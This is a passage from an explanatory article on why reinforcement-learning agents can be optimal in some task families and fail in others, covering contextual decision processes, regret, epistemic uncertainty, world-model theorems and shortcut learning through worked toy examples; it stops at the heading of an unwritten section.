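# Context-specific competence in reinforcement learning: agents that are optimal in some task families and fail in others

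## Tasks, contexts and what an optimal policy is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) lists Atari games, the magnetic control of plasma and the steering of stratospheric balloons among the field's successes, but notes that the resulting agents typically do not transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in. Sometimes an agent solves one group of tasks almost every time but fails another group that seems to require the same ability.

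The label "non-robust OP agent" comes from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to simulated agents that pass some families of hidden-object tests and fail others. OP stands for object permanence, which means behaving as though objects continue to exist when out of sight. It does not stand for "optimal policy", the reinforcement learning term for the best possible rule of action. But optimal policies raise the same question in formal terms, since a rule can be the best possible one for a given set of tasks and fail on another set.

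### A single task

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. In a maze, for example, the state is the agent's position, the actions are steps in four directions, the transition function keeps the agent in place when it walks into a wall, and the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

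A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from the start of an episode to its end collects a series of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

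The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how fast rewards lose weight with delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the plain sum of rewards may not exist if episodes have no length limit. Discounting solves this problem, and the other common solution is to fix the number of steps.

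Chance can enter through the starting state, the transitions and the policy itself, so two runs of one policy may bring different returns. What one compares is therefore the expected return, the average over all these sources of chance. In the form that Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use, the expected return and the optimal policy are

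$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi).$$

A policy is optimal relative to a particular process, with its own transitions and rewards. If either changes, a different policy may be optimal. Several policies can be optimal for the same process and still behave quite differently in situations that the process never produces. An optimal policy can also fail often, because it only has to do at least as well as every other policy, and in a game of pure luck the best policy loses as much as any other.

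Agents often observe only part of the state. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds an observation function that determines what the agent receives. In a test of object permanence, for example, the reward is always part of the state, but the agent's observations omit it while it is hidden. During that time, a policy that reacts only to the current observation has no information about where the reward is. Kirk and colleagues therefore let a policy take the whole history of an episode as input, which an agent can handle with some form of memory.

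### Many tasks at once

A Markov decision process describes one task, so studying agents that do well in some tasks and badly in others requires a model of many tasks. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced one in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their model has a set of contexts $C$ and a function that maps each context $c$ to its own Markov decision process. These processes share states and actions, but their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states may depend on $c$. Their motivating example was a large website, where a visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to an article or advertisement but don't change during a visit.

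The environment sets the context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends, whereas the state can change at every step. Weltevrede and colleagues use a small grid of four connected rooms, in which the context consists of the agent's starting position and orientation, the goal's location and the positions of the doorways. The starting position is part of the context because it stays the same for the whole episode, even as the agent moves.

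Hallak and colleagues let the environment choose the context "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion", and so assumed no particular probabilities. Kirk and colleagues add a distribution $p(c)$ from which the environment draws the context. With that addition one can score a policy on the whole collection by averaging over contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[V(\pi, c)\big] = \sum_{c} p(c)\, V(\pi, c),$$

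where $V(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of the policy in context $c$, and the sum applies when the contexts can be listed one by one. An optimal policy for the collection is one with the highest $J$.

The weights $p(c)$ are part of the problem statement, and somebody chose them. Two researchers with the same contexts and different weights can arrive at different optimal policies without either making a mistake. A context with a weight of one in a thousand barely moves $J$, whatever the agent does there, and a context with a weight of zero does not move it at all. (Some researchers train for the worst case instead of the average, at the price, as Biedenkapp notes, of overly cautious behaviour.)

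It also matters whether the agent can tell which context it is in. Biedenkapp separates context-aware policies, which receive the context $c$ as an input, from context-oblivious ones, which receive only the ordinary observation. In his toy example, context and action are each either 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when the two differ. A context-aware agent can earn 1 every time, while an agent without access to $c$ has an expected reward of 0.5 whatever it does if both contexts are equally likely. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because an agent that is not given $c$ may still infer the context from its observations, such as the positions of the walls in a maze.

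### Training contexts, held-out contexts and task families

For a long time, much of the field tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. In a 2021 literature review, Kirk and colleagues reported that the resulting policies did badly after slight changes to a level, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting position was new. Their framework splits the contexts into a training set $C_{train}$ and a testing set $C_{test}$. The agent interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps. Its policy is then scored by computing $J$ over $C_{test}$, with no further training. They call this problem zero-shot policy transfer, and they call success on held-out contexts, which the agent did not meet in training, zero-shot generalisation. The agent may not learn from one test episode to the next, but a policy with memory may adjust within a single episode.

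The running example is Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI in which a program generates each level from a seed number. The seed is the context. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range.

Held-out contexts can lie near the training contexts or far from them. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use tasks in which the context is a physical quantity, such as the length of a pendulum that the agent must swing upright. The agent must interpolate when the test length is within the range of training lengths and extrapolate when it is outside that range. When two quantities vary, there is an intermediate case that Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which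 each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, an agent might train on long poles under weak gravity and short poles under strong gravity, and then meet a long pole under strong gravity.

Some tasks, however, differ in kind rather than degree. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) study only continuous quantities such as gravity and pole length, because they consider generalisation to unseen values of a discrete parameter not well defined. Task families, which are groups of task instances built on one design ("paradigms" in experimental psychology), often differ in this discrete way. One family used by Burden and colleagues has three possible hiding places for a reward, modelled on the cups in a test for primates, and another hides the reward in one of up to twelve holes in the floor. Instances within each family vary in many details, but the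 whole layout changes between the two families, and there is no scale for measuring how far an agent must generalise from one to the other.

In the formal model a family $F$ is a subset of the contexts. Kirk and colleagues show how to restrict a contextual process to a subset: drop the other contexts and rescale the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. The average over what is left, $J_F(\pi)$, is the policy's score on that family, and if every context belongs to exactly one family the overall score is the weighted sum

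$$J(\pi) = \sum_F P(F)\, J_F(\pi), \qquad P(F) = \sum_{c \in F} p(c).$$

An agent with a moderate $J$ may perform moderately in every family, or very well in half of them and very badly in the rest. The Procgen protocol does not test for this difference, because it treats each game as a separate contextual process. A good score shows that an agent can handle new levels of a game it was trained on, but not how well it would play a different game.

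### Two doors

A very small example is enough to make these distinctions concrete. An agent stands in front of two doors, one on the left and one on the right. It opens one of them and the episode ends. The reward is 1 if the prize is behind that door and 0 if it is not, so the expected return is simply the probability of success. There are three task families:

- In family A one door is green and the other grey. The green door is always on the left, and the prize is behind it.
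- Family B has the same doors with their places exchanged. The green door is on the right, and the prize is again behind it.
- In family C neither door has any colour, and a coin toss in each episode decides which side the prize is on.

The policy "go left" always opens the left door. The policy "go green" opens the green door, or a random door if neither is green. In family A the two are indistinguishable because they always open the same door as each other, and both always succeed. In family B "go left" always fails and "go green" always succeeds. In family C every policy succeeds half the time on average, because a policy that opens the left door with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for any $q$.

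Let the three families occur with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Then

$$J(\text{go left}) = p_A + \tfrac{1}{2}p_C, \qquad J(\text{go green}) = p_A + p_B + \tfrac{1}{2}p_C,$$

and the difference between the two scores is exactly $p_B$. If the agent trains only on A, or on any mixture of A and C, the two policies earn the same expected return and both are optimal.

### Regret

Raw return is a poor guide to where the agent is at fault. "Go left" expects 0 in family B and 0.5 in family C, and a reader of those two numbers might conclude that it is bad at one and mediocre at the other. But in C nobody could do better. A fairer measure sets the agent's result against the best one available. The regret of a policy in a context is the best expected return achievable there minus the policy's own:

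$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', c) - V(\pi, c).$$

| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable expected return | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected return of "go left" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected return of "go green" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regret of "go left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret of "go green" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have regret 0 in family C, although both fail in half of its episodes. The only regret above zero is that of "go left" in family B, where success was possible. A policy is robust if its regret stays low across a stated set of contexts, including held-out ones. Of the two policies, only "go green" is robust over these three families. "Go left" is a simple example of context-specific competence, which is reliable success in some task families together with failure in others where success was possible.

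The zeros in the last column depend on what counts as a context. If family C is treated as two contexts, "prize on the left" and "prize on the right", the best policy for each earns 1, and every policy has an average regret of 0.5. Hallak and colleagues measure regret in roughly this way. They compare the agent with an all-knowing one that applies the right policy for the true context from the first step. They acknowledge that some loss is then certain in every new episode, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and they leave a more informative definition to later work. Kirk and colleagues count a seed that fixes the layout of a level as a context, but they do not treat the randomness of a process as a hidden context merely because a simulator could in principle control it, since nobody can control it in the real world. The two-door example follows their convention,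 so the coin toss in family C is chance within a single context, and the best possible expected return is 0.5.

The same issue arises in test design. Suppose the doors in families A and B were both grey. The agent could not tell the families apart, and a policy that goes left with probability $q$ would have regret $1-q$ in one and $q$ in the other. These regrets add up to 1 for every policy, so every policy would fail to some degree in at least one family, and a low score would be the fault of the test. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019), Irpan and Song required generalisation benchmarks to avoid such situations. Applying this principle, Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards differ between contexts, the agent often needs some indication of the goal so that a single policy can solve them all. The green paint provides that indication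 for A and B.

A success rate can be misleading unless it is compared with the best achievable rate. The policy "go left" succeeds in half the episodes on an equal mixture of A and B, just as it does in family C, but its average regret is 0.5 on the mixture and 0 in C.

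## Why a policy can be optimal in some contexts and fail in others

"Go left" and "go green" tie in family A, where the green door is on the left, but only "go green" succeeds in family B, where it is on the right. The same thing can happen in much larger tasks, and the general argument has four premises:

1. A policy is optimal only relative to a distribution of contexts.
2. If a context has no weight in that distribution, the score does not depend on what the policy does in situations that only this context produces.
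3. Many policies therefore tie for the best score in training and behave differently elsewhere.
4. The biases of the learning method decide which of the tied policies the agent learns.

It follows that an agent can have the best possible training score and still fail in another context where success was possible.

### Ties between policies

The first three premises are mathematical, and the first two follow directly from the definition of $J$. The restriction to situations that only the unweighted context produces is necessary. A "situation" is whatever the policy takes as input, either a single observation or the whole history of the episode. Suppose an agent trains on an equal mixture of A and B, so it has to open the green door on whichever side it appears. Suppose also that a new family, D, has doors that look exactly as they do in B, but the prize is behind the grey door on the left.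 D has no weight in training, but training on B has already settled what the agent does when it sees a green door on the right. Every policy that is optimal for A and B therefore fails in every episode of D. No single policy could succeed in both B and D, since the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent that trains on A alone never sees a green door on the right, so an optimal policy for A may do anything when one appears.

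The number of policies that tie for the best training score grows quickly with the number of situations that never arise in training. Suppose there are ten such situations and the agent has four actions in each. Any policy that is optimal in training then has $4^{10}$, or about a million, versions that differ only in those ten situations and earn the same training score. If exactly one action is right in each situation, only one of these versions gets all ten right.

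Both policies score 1 when all episodes come from A. If a share $p$ of the episodes comes from the missing context B, the score of "go left" drops to $1-p$. This breaks the tie, but only weakly when $p$ is small. At $p = 0.01$, failing in every episode of B lowers its score by only 0.01.

There is a general bound behind this example. Assume that some single policy achieves the best expected return in every context, and write $J^*$ for its score. The shortfall of any other policy is then the weighted sum of its regrets:

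$$J^* - J(\pi) = \sum_c p(c)\,\text{Regret}(\pi, c).$$

Regret is never negative, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score has a regret of at most $\varepsilon / p(c)$ in context $c$. An optimal policy therefore has no regret in any context with positive weight. But trained agents are rarely optimal, and when $\varepsilon$ and $p(c)$ are both 0.01, the bound is 1, which allows complete failure in the two-door task. Training may also miss a rare context by chance. If the designers draw 200 training contexts at random and B makes up 1% of the distribution, the chance that none of the 200 comes from B is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

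When several policies are equally good in training, a learning method's biases can affect which one the agent learns. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives a simple example in which an agent has to reach a goal and can start by going up or down. One path leads to the goal from above and 99 lead to it from below, all equally good. Standard methods have no preference between the two directions. A method that Rahme derives from statistical physics favours states with many good continuations, so it goes down 99 times as often as up. Both kinds of agent are optimal here, but if somebody blocked the upper path, an agent that had settled on going up would be stuck, while one that mostly goes down would rarely meet the obstacle. A bias towards the simplest available cue is less helpful, because the learner may settle on a shortcut, which is a cue or habit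 that earns reward in the training contexts but does not hold in others.

The argument shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur. A learner whose biases happen to suit the held-out contexts may pick a good policy even when bad ones far outnumber the good.

### Uncertainty about the context

A policy that is optimal in its training contexts can fail in new ones even when both come from the same distribution. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure unambiguously. In the training zoos the map is the better choice, because the robot has learned to read those particular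 maps perfectly. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would do better to peek.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so formally the task is fully observed. But a robot that cannot read the map reliably is in much the same position as one whose observations leave out the otters' location. Ghosh and colleagues turn this idea into a model that they call the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP abbreviates partially observable Markov decision process and "epistemic" means that the missing information is due to the agent's limited knowledge, not to its sensors. After training, many different decision processes are still compatible with the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$. Each episode begins with a random draw of one process $M$ from this distribution. The process stays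 the same until the episode ends, and the agent observes the ordinary state $s$ but not which $M$ it is in. The score of a policy is

$$J_{po}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

and they prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the true process comes from the distribution the agent assumed before training. The formula has the same form as $J$, but the weights are now beliefs instead of frequencies.

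The two-door example fits this model well. After training on A, an agent might consider two hypotheses, "the prize is behind the green door" and "the prize is on the left". Both predicted every training episode with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however many episodes of A the agent sees. If the agent then has one attempt at B, the best it can do is follow whichever hypothesis it favoured before training. The learner's bias in this model is its prior belief. With a second attempt, it could do better by opening the other door if the first was empty.

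In the main example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category, trying again with the same picture until it is right. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and a correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Suppose the agent assigns a new picture a probability of 0.6 of showing a shirt and 0.4 of showing a coat, and that these probabilities are accurate.

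- If the agent always repeats the likelier label, it is right at once in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% it never finishes.
- If it has no memory and says "shirt" with probability $q$ at every step, it needs $1/q$ guesses on average when the picture shows a shirt and $1/(1-q)$ when it shows a coat. The overall average is $0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$. This is smallest when $q$ and $1-q$ are in the ratio $\sqrt{0.6} : \sqrt{0.4}$, which gives $q \approx 0.55$.
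- If it remembers its guesses, it can say "shirt" first and "coat" second, and it needs $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ guesses.

| Policy | First guess correct | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeat "shirt" | 60% | No finite average |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 50% | 2 |
| Say "shirt" with probability 0.6 | 52% | 2 |
| Say "shirt" with probability 0.55 | 51% | 1.98 |
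| Eliminate wrong labels | 60% | 1.4 |

If the agent had only one guess, repeating and eliminating would both score 60%. They differ only in what they do after a mistake, and an agent that has mastered its training pictures makes no mistakes on them.

Ghosh and colleagues ran this task with a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, on 10,000 training pictures with a limit of 20 guesses. The learned policy gave the same label at every step, so on a new picture it was either right immediately or wrong until the guesses ran out. They compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better on the test pictures, so the algorithm had learned the policy that generalized worst of the three.

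Their proofs contain more extreme cases. In one, the agent is 99% sure that the action "switch" gives a reward of 1 per step, but there is a 1% chance that it gives −199. The policy "always switch" then has a 99% chance of being optimal, but its expected reward is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$ per step. An agent that chooses at random between switching and staying put, which gives 0, expects to lose only half as much. In another case, the agent considers two processes equally likely. One action gives 1 in the first process and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0 in both. The third action is the best choice for an agent without memory, although it is not optimal in either process.

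Randomness helped in the guessing task, but adding it everywhere can make a policy worse. Suppose a branching corridor has 20 left-or-right choices in a row, with a prize that is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end, and a wrong turn sends the agent back to the start. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, so each attempt succeeds half the time. If the agent also takes a wrong turn with probability 0.1 at each of the other 19 junctions, the success rate per attempt falls to about 7%.

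Ghosh and colleagues approximated the best policy under uncertainty by training four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement between them. On four Procgen games, this method had clearly higher test returns than the standard algorithm PPO in three and matched it in the fourth. They chose these games because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance in them, so the size of the gain may not be typical. The result for PPO alone is perhaps more informative. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, further optimisation on those levels made the agent worse on the test levels, and its test return ended below that of the random policy it had started with.

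More recent work adds causal structure to this approach. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each possible change of domain as an intervention on a causal model. The agent doesn't know which domain it is in, so it plans with a joint belief about the domain and the current state.

### Optimal somewhere

Frequencies and beliefs are both weights that somebody has to choose. Pareto optimality is a notion of optimality that doesn't require weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. In the set of families A, B and C, "go left" is not Pareto optimal, because "go green" does equally well in A and C and better in B.

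Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that a policy which maximises average reward over a weighted mixture of environments is Pareto optimal. He regarded this property as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal, but it turned out to be a very weak one. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all lower semicomputable environments, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the same result for any class that contains all computable environments.

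The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history. One can construct an environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take and reward 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments". Family D is a buddy environment for "go left". When D is added to A, B and C, "go left" scores 1 in D and "go green" scores 0, so neither policy dominates the other any more. Each constructed environment needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

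The theorem establishes only that no policy dominates another, which is weaker than the claim that every policy is optimal in some environment. For computable policies, the stronger claim is also easy to prove. For any such policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the agent follows the policy and 0 forever after the first deviation. The policy is optimal in that environment. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, is therefore optimal in some environment, so saying this of an agent is uninformative unless one knows which environment.

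Giving every environment a positive weight does not solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all the environments in their class, giving each a positive weight. They show that for any computable policy, one can choose the weights so that the policy scores almost as high as possible. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that uses these weights as its prior belief sticks to the policy as long as the policy's expected rewards are not close to zero, so it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. When predicting random-looking bits, it might keep getting only a third of them right, while coin tosses would get half of them right.

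These results are a good reason not to read much into optimality by itself, but they are weak evidence about trained agents because they depend on environments designed to reward one policy and punish all others. Leike and Hutter themselves consider the constructions behind such priors unnatural.

### Contexts that share structure

The main objection to the argument from ties is that the contexts an agent meets in practice are not arbitrary. Walls block movement in every maze and hidden objects stay where they are, so an agent that does well in many contexts may need knowledge that also holds in the others. Two theorems, mainly from researchers at Google DeepMind, make this objection precise.

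*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of causally related variables. The environment changes through local interventions, which transform a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for instance by fixing it or moving an object by a set distance. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and has to decide without further training. If its regret is at most $\delta$ for every possible mixture of such interventions, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the reward. The model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and is zero for an optimal agent. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret decisions for all these interventions.

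A simplified medical example shows how the proof works. Treating a patient earns 1 if the patient is ill, waiting earns 1 if the patient is healthy, and 20% of patients are ill, so an optimal doctor waits. If the doctor learns that a share $q$ of the patients has been replaced by people who are certainly ill, the probability of illness rises to $0.2 + 0.8q$. Treatment becomes the better choice when this probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when $q$ exceeds 0.375. An observer who did not know the original rate of illness could calculate it from the value of $q$ at which the doctor switches to treatment. A doctor with a wrong idea of the rate would switch at the wrong value and incur regret. With enough such mixtures of patients, Richens and Everitt recover both the probabilities and which variable causes which.

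The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, and when the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also does not apply to some rare, finely tuned environments. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential problems in which decisions do affect the environment.

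Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment is a Markov process with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent observes the state fully. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, such as "repair the machine in these steps, or find an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if it achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with

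$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here, "world model" means such a set of estimates. Elsewhere the term is used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists generative video models and learned simulators among its uses. For a transition with $P = 0.5$, an agent that fails at most 10% of the time relative to the best possible, on goals up to depth 51, gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability. An agent with a 90% failure rate, measured the same way, would give the same accuracy at depth 451. An agent therefore needs a good deal of knowledge to succeed at long tasks, even rarely.

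The estimates again come from the points at which the agent changes its choice. To find the probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can offer the agent two goals. Both require it to take the action in the first state a hundred times. It achieves one goal if the action leads to the second state at most $k$ times, and the other if it does so more than $k$ times. The agent must commit to a goal with its first move, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. If its choice changes when $k$ is around 30, the probability is about 0.3.

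Richens and colleagues also prove that no comparable result holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can be optimal at all of these goals, and its policy still gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The two-door agents' episodes end after one action, so they have only immediate goals, and their success in family A is no evidence of a world model.

### What the theorems leave open for narrow agents

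Both theorems assume an agent that has low regret across a very large set of shifts or goals. An agent that succeeds in three task families and fails in two others does not meet this condition, so neither theorem applies to it. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model, and they do not prove how much. They also point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, so training on many contexts does not guarantee that an agent will learn one.

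The theorems imply that an agent without an accurate model must exceed the regret bound for at least one shift or goal in the required set, which supports the argument from ties. They do not identify which shift or goal it will be. They also show that ties can matter less when the set of contexts is rich enough, because two policies with low regret in all of those contexts must encode nearly the same model of the environment, even if they differ in detail. If training includes only family A, however, "go left" and "go green" need not share anything except that they open the same door in that family.

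The main question is how large the set must be, and the 2025 result favours the objection more than it first appears to. The proof uses only $n$ well-chosen goals of depth $n$, not every goal of that depth. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can master some small sets of simple tasks only if it knows enough, in principle, to handle any task in that environment. The number of task families in which an agent succeeds may therefore matter less than which families they are.

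An agent can also have an accurate model of its environment and still fail. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, as long as the agent's average regret on long goals was low. Although this is one small artificial environment, it is a clear counterexample to the inference that an agent that fails at some goals has no accurate model. Conversely, when an agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply, its policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues stress that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

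An agent that is competent at every goal in one maze must have a model of that maze, but it may have no model of a maze with different walls. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. For example, suppose two features of the state always change together because one causes the other. To plan in the original environment, the agent needs only their joint probabilities. If someone then alters one feature directly, the agent needs to know which of them was the cause. Task families often differ in their layout or rules, so competence across them usually depends on adapting to new environments.

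*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random and to environments they only partly observe. For fully observed environments, the extension to random behaviour requires a failure rate below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals in the test above achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller class of goals is enough, in which the agent never has to choose between more than two sequences.

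In the 2024 and 2025 theorems, the agent receives the shift or the goal as an input, but an agent that enters an unfamiliar task family usually gets no such label. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes this input, so the agent observes only its own trajectory and must keep any information it needs about the world in memory. Such an agent can fail in a task family because it lacks a model of that family, or because it has the model but has not identified which family it is in.

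## How training divides competence between tasks

Even if the algorithm works correctly, ordinary training can leave an agent without the knowledge a task family requires or the means to recognise the family. The agent's own behaviour can keep it away from situations it needs to learn from. Irrelevant details in its observations can predict reward just as well as relevant ones. Progress in one task can delay progress in another, and when the context is hidden, the agent has to use a single policy for cases that require different actions.

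### Habits that work only on the agent's usual path

Ties between policies arise when designers leave contexts out of training, but an agent can also narrow its own experience. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use the term "policy confounding" for cases where an agent's behaviour creates a correlation that the agent then relies on.

The main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only once. If it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location reveals which signal it saw. It can then forget the colour and still reach the right goal every time by a shortest path.

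The formal definition uses the do-operator from causal inference, which marks the difference between finding something in a certain condition and putting it there. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's policy takes into account, in this case its location. Policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

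or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. An agent that follows the optimal policy and finds itself at the green goal always gets 1. If somebody sets an agent down at the green goal without regard to the signal, it may get 1 or −1.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with the PPO algorithm and regularly tested them in a second version, where a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. Averaged over ten random seeds, the return rose in both versions at first. Once the agents had committed to fixed paths, their return in the icy version fell. To check the cause, Suau and colleagues fed the policy network the same observations twice, with the colour of the signal switched the second time, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch made a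 large difference at the far end of the upper path, where the agents needed the signal. After 100,000 steps, it made a difference only at the start.

The detours that the ice causes were also possible in the original maze, where an agent could have walked from one path to the other, so the failure isn't simply due to a new condition. Poor memory doesn't explain it either, because a similar failure occurs in Diversion, a maze where the agent observes its full position. The agent's best route there stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in, and it fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row. Suau and colleagues built these tiny mazes to expose the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic tasks.

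### Irrelevant features of the observations

An agent may also associate reward with features of its observations that are irrelevant to how the task works. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agents earned reward for moving right and trained on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000. Maps of the pixels that most influenced their choices highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures.

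They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels. In the opposite experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so these gains, though modest, are probably real. Covering the scoreboard removed only one of several shortcuts, and others, such as the clouds, were still visible.

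Suau and colleagues count the Sonic result as policy confounding, because a timer indicates the character's position only if the agent runs the same course at the same speed each time. Song and colleagues separate the two effects in their other experiments. They keep the task unchanged and build each observation from two parts, one that depends on the state in the same way in every level and one whose dependence on the state differs between levels. The second part is therefore a reliable guide within a level whatever path the agent takes, but useless in the next level.

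A simplified version of Song and colleagues' linear model shows why training doesn't remove the problem. The state is a number $s$, and the best action is to output $s$. The agent observes $s$ and $g \cdot s$, where $g$ is a constant that depends on the level. Its output is $w_1 s + w_2 g s$. If the only training level has $g = 1$, any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, sets each weight to one half if both start at zero. In a new level with $g = -1$, the agent then outputs 0 whatever the state is. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of their model, gradient descent cannot remove the weight on the level-specific part. In simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

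### Competition between tasks

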